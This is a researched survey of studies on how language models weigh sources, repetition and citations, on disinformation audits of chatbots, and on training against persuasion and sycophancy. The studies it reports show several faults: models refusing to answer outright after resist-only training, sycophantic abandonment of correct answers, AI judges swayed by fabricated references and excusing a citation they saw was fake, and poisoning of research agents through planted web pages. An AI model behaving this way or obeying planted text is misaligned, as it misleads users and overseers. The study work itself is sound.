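Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how source names and repetition affect a model's answer. They tested 13 downloadable models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 7,440 conflicts about fictional entities, such as people, buildings and companies, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In each conflict, the model read two tables that differed in one value. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to pick one of the two values, and the researchers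 recorded the probability it gave to each.

They invented the sources too: government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The main measure is source preference:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Here A is the answer in one of the tables. As a made-up example, suppose a model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.56 when neither table names a source, because it has a slight bias towards whichever table comes first. Naming the registry above that table and a social media user above the other raises the probability to 0.71, so the source preference is 0.15, or 15 points towards the registry. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability might rise from 0.44 to 0.57, or 13 points, so the average preference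 is 14 points. The subtraction removes the effect of the model's bias towards the first table. The measure covers only the answer, and the models in this experiment didn't cite anything.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, the models overall preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Some gaps were small, though. Gemma 3 4B favoured government agencies over unnamed sources by 29.6 points, but over social media users by only 3.4.

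The models also favoured newspapers with a high circulation and users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

The order mostly held when the models could also answer "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose that reply, though it would be sensible when two unsourced tables disagree. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%.

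Asking a model directly which of two sources is more credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. When Schuster and colleagues did so, in 139 of 195 comparisons the stated preference pointed the same way as the observed one but was stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way.

Ranking a civil registry above an anonymous user is reasonable for a date of birth, but no ranking of sources suits every question. The researchers cite the example of a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

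### Two names or two copies

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users again, and varied the number of users and the number of copies separately:

| What the model read against one government table | Users named | Copies | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table that named two users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
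| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

The models still favoured the government's answer when two names appeared above a single table, but all 13 favoured the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice. A second copy of the table shifted the models towards the social media answer by about 28 to 30 points, and a second name by only about 4 to 6. The second name should matter more, because a second user might have checked the date independently, while the same user's table printed twice gives no new reason to believe it.

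Repetition also helped claims without any source. Gemma 3 4B preferred the government agency by 29.6 points, but showing the unsourced table twice shifted that preference by 45.9 points, so the model then favored the unsourced claim by about 16 points. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side named a source, so naming one offers some protection.

The researchers added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, which ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It moved the models back towards the government's answer, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. It helped more against one user's repeated table than against two users who agreed, as it should. Combining a credibility instruction with extra training worked better on the one small model they retrained.

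People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect. As Schuster and colleagues note, psychologists have found since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, and that this effect can outweigh what they know about the source. The usual explanation is that the statement feels familiar the second time. That explanation may not apply to a language model, which has both copies in its context at once.

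This experiment isolates repetition well, but its setup is very different from a web search. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning step by step, and they read two or three short tables with equally plausible values. A search system could also delete exact duplicates before the model reads them. Reworded copies are harder to remove because they can look just like independent reports, and deleting every page that agrees with another would throw away real evidence.

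### Preferences among real outlets

Invented newspapers have no reputation, but real ones do. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested whether an outlet's name affects which articles a model cites. They took 1,340 news events from 2024 and, for each, one article from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by the website AllSides. They gave five models a question and both articles, in both orders, and asked for an answer with citations. Their score is

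(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

Every model cited the left-leaning outlets more often. Scores ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, and GPT-4o scored 9.2%. The researchers interpret the 10.6% score as meaning that the model is 10.6% more likely to cite left-leaning sources, but the formula implies a larger gap. Out of 100 citations, about 55 would go to left-leaning outlets and 45 to right-leaning ones, a difference of roughly 24%.

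The bias shrank when the researchers removed the outlets' names and nearly reversed when they swapped the names between articles, so the citations depended mostly on the name. GPT-4o identified an outlet's political side 99.8% of the time from its name, but only 63.6% of the time from the text of an article. BM25 and five embedding models ranked the same articles with little political bias, which suggests that the bias arises when a language model reads the results.

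This is a fixed-context experiment, but unlike the test with invented sources, it counts actual citations. It doesn't show whether a model favours an outlet for its politics, its reputation for accuracy or its fame, because swapping the names changes all of these together.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models two items with the same meaning under different source names and asked which was better. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. The preferences also varied by subject in a way that seems sensible, favouring sources in the fields they are known for. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but 19% for computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics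 and 51% for groceries.

Other preferences are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle. Some models also treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years, which is a persuasion effect because both phrases state the same fact.

Khan and colleagues also had models choose among left, centre and right articles on 3,855 events from AllSides. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices shifted when the researchers swapped the outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased the skew. Dai and colleagues found that instructions to be unbiased made the citation bias worse in nearly all cases. A better prompt may help, since *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in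 Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search for prompts that reduced this kind of bias.

Chatbots also differ in which outlets they prefer. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave three chatbots a list of ten outlets to draw on. ChatGPT and Claude cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN most, and rarely cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. Gemini went outside the list for 99.4% of its citations.

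### One false claim on hundreds of websites

If repetition can outweigh a source's standing, publishing a false claim on many websites might change what chatbots tell people. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news websites. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that it had 370 sites and published about six million articles in 2025. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed the network's German edition and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. Many articles can therefore come from the same few posts.

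Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published the first widely cited audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The ten chatbots it tested, listed in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025), included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reused five of NewsGuard's questions a month later and added eight new ones. NewsGuard ran another round in January 2026.

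Two later audits cover other pro-Kremlin sources. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | What it tested | Answers that repeated or supported a contested or false claim |
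|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, ten chatbots | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, four chatbots | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five claims, several chatbots | About 50% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models | 70% and 71% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the auditors asked very different questions. The 5% comes from a study that disputes NewsGuard's first result. Its researchers object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it chose obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters. They also say it grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

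The researchers also counted citations and found that 34 of the 416 answers (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all 34 came from Copilot, and only four used the site to support the false claim. Fourteen were responses to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 were responses to the researchers' own questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers conclude that models usually cite these sites because reliable sources have published little or nothing on the topic, which is called a data void, rather than because a campaign has succeeded in manipulating the models.

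Their figures rest on only 13 questions, each put to the chatbots 32 times, so a different choice of questions could easily have given a different rate. GDI's result supports their explanation but not their reassurance, because on topics chosen for their lack of coverage, two newer models repeated contested or false claims in about seven of ten answers. The two explanations also overlap, since a network that publishes millions of articles can invent a story that no reliable outlet has covered.

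Chatbots may also be unable to read some reliable reporting. The American think tank FDD (2026) cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. Coverage also varies by language. Pplware describes a test in which journalists asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

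None of these audits measured the effect of repetition itself, which would require varying the number of copies in the model's context, as Schuster and colleagues did. In a data void, the model may find the false claim and nothing that contradicts it, so even a model that ignored repetition could accept the claim. The extra copies may matter more at retrieval, because they give the network more pages that could match a query.

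Citation counts alone don't show how far such claims reach. In the NDR test, chatbots named the Pravda network as a source for only two of 30 queries. But a chatbot can use a claim without naming its origin. Demos found that 31% of answers did this, while 52% rebutted the claim directly. Even rare links can matter to a small site. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state and pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions in the last quarter of 2025. Chatbots supplied a tiny share of the traffic to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, but Claude alone accounted for almost 10% of referrals to one Pravda site.

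A false claim may not need many copies. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many searches and write a long report. In simulations, text planted on a single page of user posts got its subject into 38% to 51% of reports when a search returned that page. Commercial products also use such pages regularly, and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports went to them. Removing all user posts from the search results blocked the planted text but made the reports worse.

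## Whether models check the evidence they cite

When an AI agent copies a planted claim into its report and links to the source page, readers can look the claim up, but the link doesn't mean that the model or anyone else has checked the claim. The word "verifiable" is ambiguous here because people use it for text that looks well supported, text that a reader could check against a real source, and text that somebody has checked.

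Three invented sentences from a seller's page show how these come apart:

| Sentence on the page | Does it look supported? | Could a reader confirm it? | What a model would find if it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It removed 94.3% of pet hair in laboratory tests." (The seller made this up.) | Yes | No | No such test |
| "The battery comes out without tools." (This is true, but has no reference.) | No | Yes | The manual says the same |
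| "It runs for 60 minutes, according to the Northfield battery report." (The report is real, but it says 40.) | Yes | No | The report contradicts the page |

A model that went by appearances would rate the pet hair figure and the battery life as credible and the only true sentence as doubtful. To do better, it would have to check the claims against the manual and the report. It can't detect the fraud from the seller's page alone, because a made-up percentage looks the same as a measured one. That is why an invented statistic could raise a page's visibility in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues.

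### Fake references in graded answers

Researchers can test whether the appearance of evidence sways a model by adding references they know to be false. Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues did this in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), an early study of models that grade answers, and found that fabricated citations could make the models grade less accurately.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured how fake references affect the judgments of six models. Each model chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers added a fake reference to one answer, such as a page number in a nonexistent book. Models don't always give the same verdict twice, so the researchers also repeated the comparison with both answers unchanged.

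| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake reference added | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The differences are approximate, because the fake-reference test used 150 questions from a larger set. They also don't show which way the verdicts changed, so some may have turned against the answer with the fake reference. Fake books and quotations changed more verdicts than fake web addresses. In the published case study, the judge gave the citation as a reason for its choice. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias, both recognized this kind of bias in 84% of cases.

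References can also lower an answer's score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes two attempts to raise a small model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which GPT-4o mini compared the model's answers with a baseline. In one, the researchers added real references on the general topic to the end of each answer. In the other, they spread five to seven more closely matched references through the text. Both attempts lowered the score, and the judge often called the citations "unnecessary". The effect of adding references therefore depends on the judge and on how well the references fit the answer.

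A newer experiment found a large effect. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A language model had added made-up studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. In a separate test using the same question set, the wrong answer was confident and the right one hedged. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

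| Judge | Confident wrong answer | Wrong answer with fake references | Fake references, with a warning | Fake references, with a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Gemma's accuracy was about chance when answers included fake references. The experiment had no comparison with unaltered answers, and the researchers altered the right answers as well as the wrong ones, so we can't tell from the table how much effect the references had by themselves. But the judges did well against confident wrong answers, which suggests that the questions were not simply too hard for them and that much of the drop probably came from the scholarly additions.

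The warning described this bias to the judge before it chose. In the second look, the judge reviewed its own verdict for the bias and then decided again. Of the 106 pairs Claude Opus 4.6 originally got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the second look corrected 28. According to Yin and colleagues, the judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false during its review, but still called its verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

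This is a different failure from being fooled, because the model had the information it needed to reject the answer and didn't use it. The published figures imply that the warning turned only about three correct verdicts into wrong ones. But it had to name the problem in advance, which is easier in an experiment than in ordinary use. When Claude was asked only about "any systematic bias" on its second look, its accuracy rose to just 80.8%.

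These fake studies backed the answer itself, which may be why they seem to have worked when the scientific references in ConflictingQA did not.

### Citation recall and citation precision

A model that answers a question with web links is in a better position than these judges, because it has the text of the pages it cites. Two measures show how well it uses them:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ all sentences that make a checkable claim

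citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about a vacuum cleaner:

| Sentence in the answer | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It weighs 2.6 kg. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| It has a washable filter. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| It runs for 60 minutes. | 1 | 0 | No |
| It is quieter than last year's model. | 0 | 0 | No |

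Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. If the chatbot deleted the bad link but kept the sentence about battery life, precision would rise to 100% even though the answer would be no better supported. Recall would stay at 50%, which is why researchers need both numbers.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023), is an early benchmark that tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Martinez reports that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

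### Google's AI Overviews

The largest of the recent audits covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. This gave verdicts on 98,020 claims:

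| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers call unsupported. For example, one Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although according to its own sources the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Still, 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim.

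The 11.0% is partly due to the method. The researchers couldn't read most social media and video pages, so a claim from one of them could count as unsupported. If those pages supported all such claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, which helps explain why only 48.2% of claims about climate and weather passed. Other errors may have lowered the rate. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which were too lenient. The step that split the Overviews into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, and nobody checked whether those facts had support.

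Citing more credible websites might not reduce unsupported claims, since Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited websites and the share of claims with support. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the websites in the Overviews averaged 0.73 and all first-page results averaged 0.61. Google's top result alone scored slightly higher than the Overviews.

A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is safe to follow, because checking each claim doesn't reveal missing warnings. Health scored highest of any topic, with 94.8% of claims supported. Yet *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a paper on Google's medical Overviews, cites an audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority of Overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

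### Support from credible pages

A cited source can also support a claim but be unreliable. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured separately whether sources supported what chatbots said and whether those sources were credible. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local issues. They put each claim to the chatbots six times, three times as someone checking it and three times as someone who believed it. They judged credibility mainly by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of websites.

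| Chatbot | Rated sources that were credible | Claims supported by any cited page | Claims supported by a credible page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75.2% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71.4% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The figures of 71.4% to 86.3% are averages over all five topics. Individual topics ranged more widely, from 65.6% for Qwen on local issues to 92.3% for Perplexity on climate change. Most of the remaining sources were of mixed quality, such as social media. Only 0.7% to 2.3% had a low rating, depending on the chatbot.

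GPT-5 ranks second for support but last for the credibility of its sources. A test that ignored credibility would rank it above GPT-4o, although a larger share of GPT-4o's claims were supported by a credible page. The gap between the two support columns is only a rough measure, because the researchers judged the groups of sources separately. For Qwen's answers on health, the share with credible support was higher than the share with any support, which would be impossible if the judgments were consistent.

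The chatbots rarely cited low-quality sources, but when they did, an answer could rely on them heavily. When Qwen cited at least one, about 60% of the factual claims in its answer rested on such sources. Together, the chatbots cited disinformation sites about 130 times on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three quarters of those sites had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network.

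GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. The model selected the mode itself, so differences in the questions may account for some of the difference.

### Why the audits don't form a trend

Someone could line up 51.5% support in 2023 with 89.0% in 2026 and conclude that AI search had become far more faithful to its sources. It may have, but these numbers can't show it, because they measure different things:

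| Audit | What it counts | What it compares with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023 | Sentences with full support | The pages cited for that sentence | 51.5% |
| Vykopal and colleagues, 2025 | Single claims with support | Five short excerpts from the cited pages | 74.1% to 86.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Single claims with full or loose support | All the pages cited in the Overview | 89.0% |

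Scoring individual claims gives a higher result than scoring whole sentences. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a sentence with two claims is fully supported 0.89² = 79% of the time, and one with three claims 70% of the time. Checking a claim against every page cited in the answer is also more lenient than checking it against the page it links to, because a wrong link doesn't lower the score if another cited page supports the claim.

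The questions also differ, since many trending searches are about sports results, while debunked claims are meant to be difficult. Xu and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support. To find a real trend, researchers would have to ask successive versions of one product the same questions and score the answers in the same way.

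### How models learn to cite

Developers teach models to cite with the same kinds of post-training that shape their other habits.

The simplest method is to train the model on demonstrations, in which people look up the answer to a question, copy out the passages they relied on, and write an answer with those passages attached. Exact quotations are useful because ordinary software can confirm that they appear on the page, although it can't confirm that they support the answer.

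Human ratings can teach a model which of its answers are better. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) first learned from recordings of people answering questions with a text-only web browser. OpenAI then had people compare pairs of its answers and used their choices as a reward. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) added a word-for-word quotation to each answer, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Its answers met both conditions for 80% of a set of real Google queries and 67% of a set of questions from a Reddit forum. When it could decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

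People are slow to read sources, so developers can use a second model to do it. This checker reads a sentence and the passage it cites, and the citing model earns a reward if the passage supports the sentence. Xu and colleagues used such a checker only for their audit, and its close agreement with people suggests that current models can do this job fairly well.

SelfCite, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, needs no separate checker. It tests what happens to the model's own sentence when the cited passage is the only text left in the context, and when it is the only text removed:

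reward = log P(sentence | cited passage alone) − log P(sentence | everything except the cited passage)

If the model would write the sentence with probability 0.20 from the cited passage alone and 0.02 without it, the reward is log(0.20 / 0.02), or about 2.3. If the cited passage is irrelevant and the probabilities are the other way round, the reward is −2.3. Chuang and colleagues reported gains of up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. The score there was citation F1, which combines recall and precision as

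F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

The chatbot's four sentences about the vacuum cleaner would score 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60, or 60 points.

### What a reward for support leaves out

Suppose two chatbots answer a question about battery life. One writes "60 minutes" and links to the seller's page, which gives that figure. The other writes "40 minutes" and links to an independent test. Both answers earn the full reward because each matches its cited page, even if the seller made up the 60 minutes. The GopherCite paper warns that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

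Another language model may have written the cited page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four AI search products and counted their links to pages classed as AI-generated. Copilot's links to such pages made up 7.6% of all citations on health, and ChatGPT's made up 2.3%. Such a page isn't necessarily wrong, but its agreement with a chatbot's answer is weak evidence if the claim came from the same source in both cases.

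Rewarding a model for claims that its cited pages support can also encourage overly cautious answers. The model can raise its score by copying sentences from a page, skipping hard parts of the question or making claims so vague that almost any page would support them. Developers can counter this by also rewarding completeness, but then they need a reliable way to judge it.

The results with fake references also suggest that the model that gives the rewards may reward invented studies if it is given only the answers and not the pages they cite. For example, a developer who based training rewards on Gemma's choices in that test would teach the new model that a false answer with a made-up study is about as good as a true one. The model that gives the rewards therefore needs the cited page, and the system has to fetch that page itself instead of relying on a quotation in the answer.

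Developers could multiply the reward for support by a credibility score for the website, so that the independent test counted for more than the seller's page. But the available ratings cover only part of the web. Xu and colleagues found scores for 60.4% of the references in Google's Overviews, and the unrated ones included many websites of brands and organizations, such as the National Football League's nfl.com. A developer who treated unrated websites as unreliable would train the model to avoid nfl.com, even though it is an excellent source for the date of a game.

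## Training models to resist persuasion

A model that cites its sources accurately can still drop a right answer when somebody argues with it. To handle arguments well, it needs to keep a right answer against a bad argument and give up a wrong answer in response to a good one. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get five right. A user then makes a bad argument against every right answer and a good argument against every wrong one. These invented results show what could happen:

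| Model | Right answers kept, out of 5 | Wrong answers corrected, out of 5 | Right at the end, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always changes its answer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighs each argument, with some errors | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If a test contained only bad arguments, a model that never changed its answers would rank first because it would keep every right answer, even though it couldn't correct any of its mistakes.

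### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, designed a method to teach both abilities together, which they call persuasion-balanced training. Its training data comes from arguments between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Both models answer a trivia question separately. (If the second model sees the first one's answer, it usually adopts it.)
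2. The models take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes one message based on logic, one on emotion and one on its own credibility. The listener writes one reply under instructions to resist and another under instructions to accept. Each message starts a new branch, so the conversation grows into a tree.
3. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. The researchers score each message by whether it gives the right answer and how many right answers follow from it.
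5. They pair up replies to the same message that give different answers, and label the one with the higher score as preferred.

The score of a message y is

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

Here correct(y) is 1 if the message gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every direct reply y′. If a model keeps a right answer and this leads to two more right answers, its message scores 3. If it gives in and the branch ends with a wrong answer, its message scores 0. Training on this pair teaches the model to resist persuasion. When the model's first answer was wrong, a reply that gives it up can score higher, so the model learns to accept persuasion instead. Resistance pairs were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds, leaving 3,554 training examples.

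The model first learns to imitate the preferred replies. It then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of post-training that learns from pairs of answers without a separate model to judge them. For each pair, DPO tries to reduce

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the preferred and rejected replies, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities before DPO began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change in the probabilities affects the loss. The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

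For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and Hase's team also trained models on acceptance pairs alone (accept-only training) or resistance pairs alone (resist-only training). These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
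| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Persuasion-balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training did best in the misinformation test, in which an opponent argued for falsehoods over several rounds. But the resist-only model corrected few of its mistakes and kept slightly fewer right answers than the untrained model. Its results varied widely because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, resist-only training raised the share of right answers kept from 27% to 55%, but cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 59% to 19%.

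Persuasion-balanced training made the two Llama models better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. With Mistral 7B, the share of right answers it kept rose from 25% to 53%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 66% to 59%. The 70B model may still have changed some answers after "Are you sure?" even though its accuracy held steady, because corrections and new errors can cancel out.

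The researchers then paired a 70B model with an 8B model. Each answered 1,000 trivia questions alone, and then the two discussed them. Without extra training, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the 70B model spoke first. The model that spoke first was the first to respond to its partner's answer, and the weaker model often talked the stronger one out of a right answer. Persuasion-balanced training of the 70B model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. When this model spoke first, its final accuracy was only 2.1 points below what it had scored alone. A 70B model trained only to resist persuasion was less accurate than its 8B partner and lowered the team's accuracy.

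The researchers analysed Llama 3.1 8B to find out what determines whether a trained model switches answers. They could predict its choice with 96% accuracy from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the rival one. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The training therefore seems to teach a model to choose the answer to which it already gives a higher probability. That works for trivia, but would probably help less with facts missing from the model's training data, such as the battery life of a new vacuum cleaner.

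### Resist-only training and overcorrection

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, compared resist-only and balanced training on multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. If a model's first answer was right, they argued for a wrong one over three turns; if it was wrong, they argued for the right one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer:

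| Method | Knowledge: right answers dropped | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers dropped | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Prompt asking for caution | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The resist-only model almost never changed its answers to safety questions, even when they were wrong. Balanced training worked well on these questions. According to the paper's abstract, it raised accuracy after misleading arguments from 4.2% to 76.5%. Part of that gain had nothing to do with persuasion, because the trained model answered 89.0% of the safety questions correctly before anyone argued with it, up from 72.0%. On knowledge questions, the model with balanced training still gave up nearly three quarters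 of its correct answers.

Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on knowledge questions. It answered 55.9% correctly at first and dropped 51.1% of those correct answers after misleading arguments, so it kept almost half of them. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its right answers in only 27.3% of cases, but that figure is the share of all questions it still answered correctly after the arguments.

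A high correction rate doesn't show that a model weighs arguments. Across the study's seven open models, the models corrected 84.4% of their wrong answers after a message that stated the right answer without an argument, compared with 82.7% after one that cited evidence. They also dropped 76.0% of their right answers after a bare statement of a wrong one.

### Training against sycophancy

Preference rewards can make a model sycophantic if the people who compare its answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training with these rewards, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model already gives. For example, if a model agrees with a false claim in 10% of its answers but in 50% of its highest-scoring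 ones, training it to produce more answers like those would make it agree more often.

Removing sycophantic answers from the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that very few training examples look sycophantic on their own, and that neither filtering the data nor penalizing individual answers helped. Penalizing the model's reliance on a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy did stop sycophancy from increasing during DPO, and it preserved the other gains from the training.

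Another approach is to train a model to ignore what the user wants to hear. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs an ordinary question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model is then trained to answer both versions the way it answered the ordinary question. The researchers measured how often the model picked the user's suggestion and how accurate it was when the user made no suggestion. Neither measure shows whether the model would still accept a correction backed by evidence.

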